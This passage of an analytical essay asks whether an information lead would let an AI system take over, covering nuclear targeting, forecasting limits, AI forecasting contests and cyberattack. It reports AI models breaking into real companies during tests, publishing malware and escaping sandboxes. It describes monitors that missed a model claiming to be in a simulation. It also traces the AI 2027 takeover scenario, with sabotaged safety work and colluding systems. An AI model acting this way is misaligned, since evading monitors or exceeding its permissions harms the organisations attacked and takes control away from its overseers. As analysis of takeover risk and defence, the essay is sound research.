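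The Americans' sensors helped less against the people who planted the bombs. A tank is easy to recognise, but a man who plans to bury a bomb tonight looks like his neighbours. Jammers that blocked the radio signals for detonating bombs did help, as did microphones that located snipers. Tips from local people were probably more useful, and people give tips to a side they trust or fear.

An AI system might do better than the US Army did in 2003. If it could read a population's messages and track everyone's phone, it would know far more than any previous occupier about who was organising resistance. Surveillance can make a given number of enforcers more effective, but the system would still need police, soldiers or robots to arrest the organisers, and a way to keep those forces loyal or under control.

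Sometimes an attacker only needs to threaten a government into meeting a demand, which can take much less force than replacing it. In Kosovo, NATO wanted the Serbian government to withdraw its troops, and that government was still there to give the order. But the attacker has to threaten something the government values, and the government has to believe that giving in will end the attacks. NATO took 78 days to persuade Milosevic, although it had overwhelming air power and was openly discussing an invasion by the end.

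### Finding nuclear weapons

An attacker that can destroy a country's army still has to worry about the country's nuclear weapons. Nuclear states keep some of their missiles in submarines or on large trucks so that an attacker can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. If better sensing revealed them all, the attacker could strike first without fear of retaliation, and the information advantage would be decisive in Bostrom's sense or close to it.

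Submarines are harder to find because sea water blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly listen for them. AI could help to pick out a faint engine from the noise of waves, animals and other ships, while engineers try to make the engines quieter. But navies need to hear a submarine often to keep track of it. If a submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour and its enemy last heard it a day ago, it could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of that position. That is an area of π × 240² ≈ 181,000 square kilometres, about three-quarters the size of the United Kingdom.

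Satellites and drones can see a missile truck when it isn't in a tunnel or under a roof. Suppose the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacker's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The truck could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the attacker can cut the delay to five minutes, the area falls to about 35 square kilometres. The area shrinks with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay to a sixth makes the area 36 times smaller. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further. This is one of the better arguments for the value of speed, and it suggests that mobile missiles on land are more at risk from AI than submarines are.

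However, the attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's missile trucks. Suppose the defender has 50, and the attacker has an independent 98 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each truck. In Operation Anaconda, American sensors found fewer than half of the enemy's positions in a single valley. In Kosovo, NATO could not determine how many vehicles it had hit, even after its investigators had walked over the ground.

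Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A new type of decoy or an unknown tunnel could save many trucks at once. In the extreme case, the attacker would have a 98 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 2 per cent chance of destroying nothing. The average number of surviving trucks would still be one, but the success of the whole attack would depend on whether the attacker had understood the defence. It could hardly find out beforehand because, as Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real enemy. Correlated errors can also help the attacker. If it could read the orders that tell the trucks where to go, it might find all of them.

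Missing 2 per cent of the enemy barely matters in an ordinary battle, but each nuclear missile that survives an attack could destroy a city, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens.

Better sensors could be dangerous even if they never became good enough for a first strike. A government that feared losing its missiles might plan to launch them as soon as it received a warning, or let junior commanders fire without orders. An officer in Petrov's position would then have less time to recognize a false alarm.

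All of this assumes the attacker has something to lose. An AI system acting for itself would need power stations, data centres and chip factories to keep running, though it may have no cities to protect. Until it had its own supplies that could survive a nuclear war, it would have nearly as much reason as a state to fear the missiles it had failed to find.

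## Does more computation bring better prediction and decisions

Sensors can show an attacker where things are now, but a plan also depends on what will happen next. Some things stay hard to predict however much anyone computes, although people who think superior information is enough expect a system with enough computing power to predict what happens next very well. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but weather forecasters, who use some of the world's largest computers, do little better than the historical average beyond about ten days.

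### Errors that keep doubling

The weather is chaotic, which means that small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's measurements are wrong by a small amount e₀, and the error doubles every T days:

error after t days = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size L, it stays useful for

t = T × log₂(L/e₀) days

The forecast range grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so multiplying the precision only adds days to the range. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise add 2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days. Another thousandfold gain adds another 20. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise.

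More computation can remove errors that come from the calculation itself, such as rounding, but it can't remove errors that come from the instruments or slow how fast errors double. Past a certain point, measurement accuracy therefore limits prediction, and quantum effects limit how precisely even a perfect instrument could measure.

In the atmosphere, errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large storms, because small eddies change faster. The formula assumes a single steady rate. As instruments improve, the remaining errors are in smaller and faster eddies, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added two days, the next added one day, the next half a day, and so on, the total gain could never exceed four days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere might have a fixed limit of this kind.

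The formula also applies only to details, and averages can be predictable even when details are not. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, a general who can't predict which trucks will break down may still have a good idea how many will.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) extends the argument to war. (The OODA loop is the military theorist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) The paper concludes that AI cannot reliably predict war because war is non-linear, meaning that effects can be out of proportion to their causes. Small causes can matter. A forecaster trying to predict how the Soviet early-warning centre would respond to a false alarm in September 1983 would have had to know that Petrov was on duty. But nobody has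 measured how fast errors grow in a war or a political crisis, so the comparison with the weather can't show how far ahead a better forecaster could predict.

### Opponents who choose at random

Weisiger's defender tosses a fair coin to decide where to put the reserve, so no amount of knowledge about the defender's mind or habits helps to predict the choice. Weather forecasts, by contrast, improve with better measurements of the atmosphere.

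The defender needs a real coin, because people who try to behave randomly usually switch too often. In the earlier example, a fair coin limited the attacker to a 60 per cent success rate. If a program could learn the defender's habits and guess the reserve's position correctly seven times in ten, the attacker would succeed 76 per cent of the time (0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 20%).

Randomising also works only for choices that a defender can change, such as a convoy's route, and not for the location of a power station.

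### Forecasts, data and aims

Even a perfect forecast doesn't settle what to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, and that this makes the good data and clear judgement about aims that prediction must be combined with more valuable. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses an umbrella to explain the difference between prediction and judgement. An AI can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent and carrying the umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance. Someone who would suffer 2 units from getting wet should leave it at home, since the expected annoyance of going without it is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units. Someone on the way to a job interview, who would suffer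 10 units, should take it, since the expected annoyance of going without it is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units.

Companies such as Amazon and FedEx benefit from AI because they have invested in collecting data and decided what they want to predict. In war, the enemy hides and fakes data, and ministers, commanders and allies often disagree about their goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that rely on AI to face a lot of uncertainty and internal argument, and to need human judgement more than before.

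The point about data applies to any AI system. An AI planning a nuclear first strike would have no previous nuclear exchange to learn from, though neither would a human general. The point about judgement is weaker for an AI acting on its own, because it would not have to find out what a government wanted. It could judge its options by the aims it already had, good or bad.

### How good AI forecasters have become

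The forecasting website Metaculus compares the best AI programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters chosen for their past accuracy. In spring 2026, both sides gave probabilities for 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot could not join the team through luck on these 99. It then combined each team's answers.

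*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that human professionals outscored bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. In spring 2025 the lead was 20 points. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the humans gave the right answer 60 per cent, a 0.26-point lead would mean the bots gave it 59.8 per cent, and a 20-point lead would mean they gave it 49 per cent. Two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time.

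Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI won it for the first time, and AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. Forecasters in the Cup can revise their answers as news arrives, and a bot can do this day and night for every question. Metaculus does not require updates in its own comparison of bots and professionals. Some of the bots' success in the Cup may therefore come from updating faster and more often rather than from better foresight.

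Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when he wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

Another comparison, ForecastBench, gives similar results. Its organisers reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.

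Some of the AI systems' skill on ForecastBench may also come from human forecasters. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and most entrants see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability at that time. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on an index where always answering "50 per cent" scores 50. They scored 68.1 with the price, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. These simple models lack the search tools of the best systems, so their scores understate how well AI can forecast without the price.

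### A ceiling or a crossing point

Bots and professionals might be level because both are close to the best possible on these questions, or because the bots are passing the professionals on their way to much better forecasts. The scores don't directly show which explanation is right because, as Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters can only be ranked against each other. Two people would tie at predicting coin tosses because nobody can do better than 50 per cent, and two beginners might tie at chess because both are bad at it.

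Absolute scores don't show how much room superforecasters have to improve either, because nobody knows how predictable the events were. On the 57 ForecastBench market questions resolved so far, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.083, where zero is perfect and always answering 50 per cent would give 0.25. If each event had a 9 per cent chance of happening, even a forecaster who knew this would have an expected error of 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.082, so the superforecasters could hardly have done better. If most of the events were instead practically certain to happen or not to happen, the superforecasters could have done much better.

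There is some evidence of a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Very different forecasters have had similar scores, and the bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was not statistically significant. Combining more bots doesn't help much either. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did.

More computation per question still seems to help. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned more before answering did better in all eight comparisons. Individual forecasters also differed a good deal in accuracy. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, which would be surprising if the bots were already predicting as well as possible.

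Humans and AI systems can also tie because they make the same mistakes. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in November. A single surprise is weak evidence, since things with a 5 per cent chance do happen, but a better forecaster could avoid erring in the same direction year after year. On balance, the two near-ties seem more likely to show AI overtaking human forecasters than both reaching a limit on prediction, though several more seasons of results would be much better evidence.

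These contests mostly test forecasts of what will happen anyway, but a planner needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if it takes a certain action. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, such as what would follow if a given party won an election, than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

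Conditional forecasts can also mislead a planner. If a bad economy makes voters throw out the government, the economy may well be bad after the opposition wins, but the opposition's victory did not cause that. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study whether AI can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real war.

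### AI advice in wargames

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one, a team of staff officers played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers discouraged them from using the AI at the start, but once they were allowed to, they immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked sensible but required resources they did not have. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and one of them still defended the plan by saying that the machine had said it was okay. The delay nearly made them lose the game.

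In the other exercise, students proposed an American response to a Chinese cyberattack and ended up with a far less aggressive policy than the AI had first recommended. They also left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the AI never suggested considering it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can only extend patterns from the past, whereas commanders must guess about situations without precedent.

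Two exercises, which Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call anecdotal, are too little evidence for that conclusion. No team worked without AI for comparison, and the students overlooked Taiwan too. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, which takes more than repeating familiar patterns. The officer's trust in a bad plan is a more lasting worry, because people will probably check a system less as it gets better. Less checking reduces the value of good advice to a state that uses AI, and it would make it easier for a deceptive AI to mislead its users.

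### Steering instead of predicting

People who think a large information advantage is decisive can reply that an agent needs only short forecasts if it can keep steering events. A cyclist can't forecast every gust of wind over the next hour, but stays upright by correcting each wobble. Suppose an object's distance from its intended course doubles every two days. An error of one millimetre would grow to about a kilometre in 40 days. But someone who measured the object's position to within a millimetre every day, and corrected it accurately, could keep it within about 1.4 millimetres of its course.

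Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA used small manoeuvres to set up a series of passes around the Moon, which sent an old spacecraft to a comet with only the fuel it had left. But NASA had good equations for the spacecraft's motion, and no opponent was trying to push it off course.

An AI steering a society would face opponents who were also making corrections. It would have to predict which way each intervention would move people, and AI systems have done worse on conditional questions of this kind. It would also need to keep observing and acting, because errors would start to grow again if people cut its connection for a month.

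An agent that reacts faster doesn't have to predict as far ahead. An AI that can respond to a change within a minute needs a good forecast for only that minute, while a government that takes a week to decide has to forecast a week ahead. This is a real advantage over a slow opponent, and the odds-playing chess engines also did best against people who had little time to think. The advantage is smaller when the action itself is slow. An AI that needs two years to build a factory has to guess what the world will be like in two years, however quickly it thinks.

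An agent can also choose plans that work under many outcomes, for example by trying several things at once. If each of ten independent schemes has a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, and the agent doesn't need to know which. But if each scheme also has a 10 per cent chance of alerting people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Schemes that share a hidden flaw would fail together.

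Another way is to collect things that are useful whatever happens, such as money, computers and allies. This needs very little foresight, and it fits Karnofsky's picture of AI systems that grow more numerous and better connected before anyone resists them. People can also prepare for many outcomes without predicting an AI's plan, by keeping reserves, backup systems and staff who know how to work without AI. Such preparations cost money and are easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

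## Is cyberattack the exception

Most of the obstacles so far are physical. An attacker needs ammunition, has to cross ground that the enemy can fire on, and may wait years for a factory. Cyberattacks seem to avoid many of these obstacles. Someone who knows about a mistake in a program may be able to exploit it from the other side of the world with an ordinary laptop. Copying an attack also takes almost no effort, so the thousandth target can be as easy to attack as the second. Cyberattack should therefore be the most likely case in which knowledge turns directly into power.

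### From a flaw to lasting control

AI is unusually well suited to finding software flaws. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that cheap machine intelligence changes the economics of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, because a searcher can try a huge number of bad ideas to find one good one. Attacks on software are often easy to check because an attacker can privately run a copy of the target's program and see whether an attack works, whereas nobody planning a nuclear first strike can rehearse it this way.

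Turning a flaw into a dependable attack takes more work, though. Many flaws only crash the program, or can be exploited only with settings that the target may not use. Even an attack that works may give the intruder very limited rights, in which case they need another flaw or a stolen password to control the whole machine, and further flaws or passwords to reach other machines.

Causing physical damage is even harder. The computer has to control equipment, such as a pump or a circuit breaker, and the intruder has to understand that equipment well enough to misuse it. Even then, mechanical safety devices may stop the damage, and staff may be able to run the equipment by hand.

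Keeping control is also difficult, because once owners know about an intruder, they can disconnect the machine, wipe it, restore it from backups and change the passwords. Secret access is easiest to keep while the attacker isn't using it for anything visible. A spy who alters nothing may stay for years, but causing a blackout prompts people to look for the intruder.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real organisations. Most cases came from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

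Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit complex flaws. One model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried and failed to pay for a phone number to register one before finding an email provider that didn't require a number. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used passwords from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

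Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in. A later search found a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the seven runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

Meta and Google had similar cases with the same testing company, Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a flaw in another company's systems, and quotes Irregular's view that this was not "a sophisticated cyber action". *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, by guessing passwords in one case and finding them in a public repository in the other two. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately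 gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Before they reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's models did something harder by escaping an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Criminals may be getting similar help. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes what Google thinks may be the first known case of criminals using AI to find an unknown flaw and develop a way to exploit it.

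These cases show that AI models can complete a real break-in without human help, and that some organisations are so poorly defended that breaking in takes little skill. They don't show how often such attempts succeed, because the companies were searching their records for incidents, and most test runs never touched a real target. None of the published cases involved physical damage, and the Claude models never tried to hide what they had done.

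In July, Anthropic thought the Claude models had behaved as they did because they had reasonably mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that they tended to disregard evidence that it was real and pursued the task recklessly. The internal research model stopped once it identified the target as real in its reasoning, but it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

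### The PHP flaws

A much larger test came in October. About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP, and two flaws in it, both more than ten years old, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, built attacks that worked. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the issue since 2024. The AI therefore helped partly by showing that a known flaw was dangerous.

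Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and they spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October. But somebody else already knew by 17 October, the date of the first observed attempt, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by the next day.

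Almost none of the attempts to exploit the PHP bug worked. Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to make much faster progress. One researcher said his team had built a working attack in less than a day, but most of the published examples worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, according to experts cited in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

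A few real break-ins came to light that week. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes a campaign against firewalls, devices that filter the traffic entering a network. The security company Dream found the attackers' logs and attributed the campaign to a Chinese group. The logs show how the number of targets fell at each stage:

| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found with an internet search tool | About 19,000 |
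| Left after a first selection | About 5,000 |
| In four chosen countries and suited to the attack | 240 |
| Broken into | 24 |
| Attacked further | 2 |

Much of this narrowing was the attackers' choice, so the table doesn't show 18,976 failed attacks. But they got into only one in ten of the firewalls they finally chose, even with an attack tailored to that equipment. The PHP flaws alone didn't give them full control, so they also exploited a flaw in Linux. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, they only left themselves a way back in. One of the other two crashed and never came back online. Still, the operation seems to have been a considerable success as espionage. Dream thinks the attackers probably kept access to the internal network of an organisation affiliated with the US government, and took passwords and a map of the network.

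Dream also found that someone had installed the AI coding tool Claude Code and used two Chinese AI models, though this doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

The alarm itself caused disruption. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. We can't tell from the low number of break-ins, because the widespread reaction may have helped keep it low. The episode shows that an attacker could cause some of the harm of an attack just by making people fear one.

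### A disabling first strike

Mitre's cyber wonder weapon would leave the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack, but the victim would still have missiles. To be decisive, the strike would also have to stop the victim's armed forces, including its nuclear forces, from acting.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. One argument for the attackers' advantage is that they need to succeed only once, and one for the defenders' is that an attacker must get through every layer of defence. Both can be true, because the odds depend on what the attacker wants. Suppose 100 organisations each have four layers of defence, and an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer. Its chance of getting into a given organisation is 0.5⁴, or about 6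 per cent. Its chance of getting into at least one of the hundred is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 99.8 per cent, but its chance of getting into all of them is practically zero.

These odds are very good for a criminal who will rob anybody, but hopeless for an attacker who must disable every missile base at once. As with the missile trucks, shared weaknesses change the odds. If all 100 organisations use the same software, and an attack that works on one works on all, the attacker has a 6 per cent chance of breaching them all. An AI system with many copies could also try far more attacks, although each failure might warn the defenders. Generous and colleagues worry that an opponent could use AI to find weaknesses faster than a country can replace its weapons. The first of the US Navy's new missile submarines, for example, will take eleven years to build if it is finished on schedule in 2031, and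 its class should serve until late in the century. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different ways to retaliate, so that one discovery can't defeat them all.

Actual cyberattacks in war have done much less. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. As Russia invaded in February 2022, another attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces relied on, but Ukraine went on fighting. Lohn thinks the limited role of cyberattack in the invasion gives some support to the view that it offers attackers less than people had believed.

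In Ukraine, Russia could also use missiles and artillery, which destroy power stations more reliably than cyberattacks do. An AI system without an army would have to rely on cyberattack much more, and might put far more effort into it. The war suggests that cyberattack adds little to a large army's firepower, but it is weaker evidence that a much better attacker could achieve little with it.

The usual protection for the most important systems is an "air gap", meaning that no network connects them to the outside world. An air gap would stop an attacker who can act only through the internet, however many flaws they knew about. Fearon lists keeping systems off networks among the precautions against a nuclear first strike.

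Even air-gapped machines, which are kept off outside networks, need updates and repairs, so people carry data to them. The Stuxnet program, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. It is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and went on enriching, so even this very sophisticated attack only caused a delay.

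An air gap may also prevent attackers from seeing what their program is doing or correcting its mistakes once it is inside, so they have to predict the whole course of the attack in advance. An AI would lose much of its speed advantage unless it could put a capable copy of itself on the isolated machines, which may not be powerful enough to run one.

Some supposedly air-gapped systems are connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, two companies that specialise in AI and security, both thought the Claude test machines had no internet access. But a model used the open connection in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August. A military network probably gets stricter checks, but an old cable or an engineer's laptop could connect it too.

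The other reply is that past attackers lacked the speed and numbers that AI would provide. In the PHP case, experts thought most targets would need a tailored attack, and skilled people can write only so many. If AI made tailoring easy, an attacker could prepare thousands of different attacks and start them all at once, before anyone had learned from the first. That would remove one of the main reasons the October attacks did so little damage. But launching more attacks would not replace a destroyed transformer or repair the AI's own data centres if the power stayed off. It would also do little to equipment like Steckler's helicopters and rifles, which mostly work without a network.

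### Who gains more from the same tools

A tool that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for the people who can fix them. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with the flaws that only they found, which on average number

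100 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose software has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10 per cent, attackers have 9 usable flaws. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half, then falls to 9 at 90 per cent and about one at 99 per cent. So if both sides' tools improve, attackers could have more usable flaws for a while and then far fewer. This assumes that new code doesn't add flaws as fast as people remove them. Even one remaining flaw may still be enough for a break-in.

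If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so who looks first matters more. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first side to use AI for attack or defence gets an advantage that is "significant but perishable". Calif, for example, used such a lead for defence when it worked quietly with the web hosts for months.

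Fixes protect only the machines that receive them. In the example where both sides find 99 per cent, attackers can still use all 99 of their flaws on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fixes. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, which is probably one reason attempts on PHP rose so quickly after the announcement. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending that day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether it had arrived. US federal agencies had until 29 October, eight days after the release, to install it. Dream dates most of the firewall attacks to 23 and 24 October, before that deadline.

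Elsewhere the fixes will take much longer. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and smaller organisations often have nobody whose job is to update them. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, notes that how fast an organisation responds may depend a good deal on its size. One round of fixes may not be enough, either. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reports that a different flaw reopened the same line of attack a month later.

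Money matters too. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant in May to improve PHP's security, but it told Reuters in October that bug reports were increasing while the number of contributors stayed about the same. AI can write fixes as well as find flaws. But someone still has to check that a fix doesn't break the millions of websites that depend on the old behaviour, whereas an attacker hardly cares if half its attacks crash.

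Lohn concludes that whether AI favours attack or defence will depend on the case. That seems right, because large companies that update their systems within hours may become safer while a small hospital with ten-year-old software becomes less safe. For a takeover, the hospital's computers matter less than those that control weapons, power and AI systems. The owners of these more critical computers can usually afford good defences, though power stations often run old equipment that operators can't easily switch off to update.

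Defenders have a further problem if the attacker is an AI system they already use, because it would not have to break in. It might even be the system that searches for flaws or watches the network for intruders. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the Claude break-ins. New monitors that can block a model's actions as it works caught such behaviour reliably, but some that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had written that the environment was a simulation and they accepted this as true.

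## What follows for takeover scenarios and for defence

The monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, and the Iraqis at 73 Easting ignored their silent outposts. Both had a warning and misread it, so how much an attacker can achieve depends partly on the defender's mistakes.

### What a takeover scenario should state

Biddle concluded that the effect of each cause of the Gulf War result depends on the others. In the simulations, with the Iraqi positions badly prepared, thermal sights saved 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis had no warning and 37 when they did. If the causes had simply added up, the two numbers would have been about the same.

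A takeover probably works the same way. The AI needs an information advantage and the means to act on it, and people have to make mistakes that it can exploit. Suppose we score each from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. At 0.9 each, the product is 0.73. If the score for people's mistakes falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, whereas the average would still be 0.63.

Nobody can measure such scores, and they aren't independent. A more intelligent system will find mistakes that a weaker one would miss, and it may get money and machines by hacking or persuading people. Those who think superior information is decisive can therefore argue that a large enough lead supplies everything else. That may be true, but then a scenario should explain how the lead supplies it, what the AI controls at each stage, and what would happen if people chose differently.

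### AI 2027, step by step

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is detailed enough to check in this way. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. One of OpenBrain's systems, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its makers intended. The story then splits into two endings. The table follows the "race" ending, in which everyone dies.

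| Date | What the AI gains | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity | Rely on it to defend the company, and keep using it when warning signs appear |
| October 2027 | Permission to design its successor, Agent-5 | Vote 6–4 to go on using Agent-4 |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-5 gets more autonomy and advises senior officials | Monitor it with weaker models and with Agent-4, which is colluding with it |
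| 2028 | Weapons, and factories making a million robots a month | Take humans out of military decisions because Agent-5 warns of Chinese weapons |
| 2029 | One system, Consensus-1, replaces the American and Chinese AIs | Accept a treaty that the AIs proposed and a system that they designed |
| 2030 | Land where people live, then a dozen biological weapons | Permit the expansion, and fail to notice the infections |

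The AI gets almost everything in the table with permission. In December 2027 there are 400,000 copies of Agent-5, each far better at AI research than any human. Kokotajlo and colleagues still think an open coup would be risky for Agent-5, because people could probably shut it down. So even in this scenario, a huge information advantage is not decisive until people have handed over weapons and factories.

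The October vote is the most important mistake. An older model, Agent-3, has found that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and build something more transparent. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In the other ending, which starts from the same evidence and information lead, the committee slows down and humans stay in control.

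A committee could plausibly vote this way, because the evidence is ambiguous and OpenBrain could lose its lead by stopping. A real company has paused training in response to clearer evidence. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. But these pauses were short, and an escape is much harder to dismiss than a suspicious pattern in test results.

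In AI 2027, Agent-5 lobbies, gives good advice and trades favours. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the scenario doesn't need superhuman persuasion. This makes its political steps more plausible, and it means they depend more on people's choices than on the AI having exceptional political skill.

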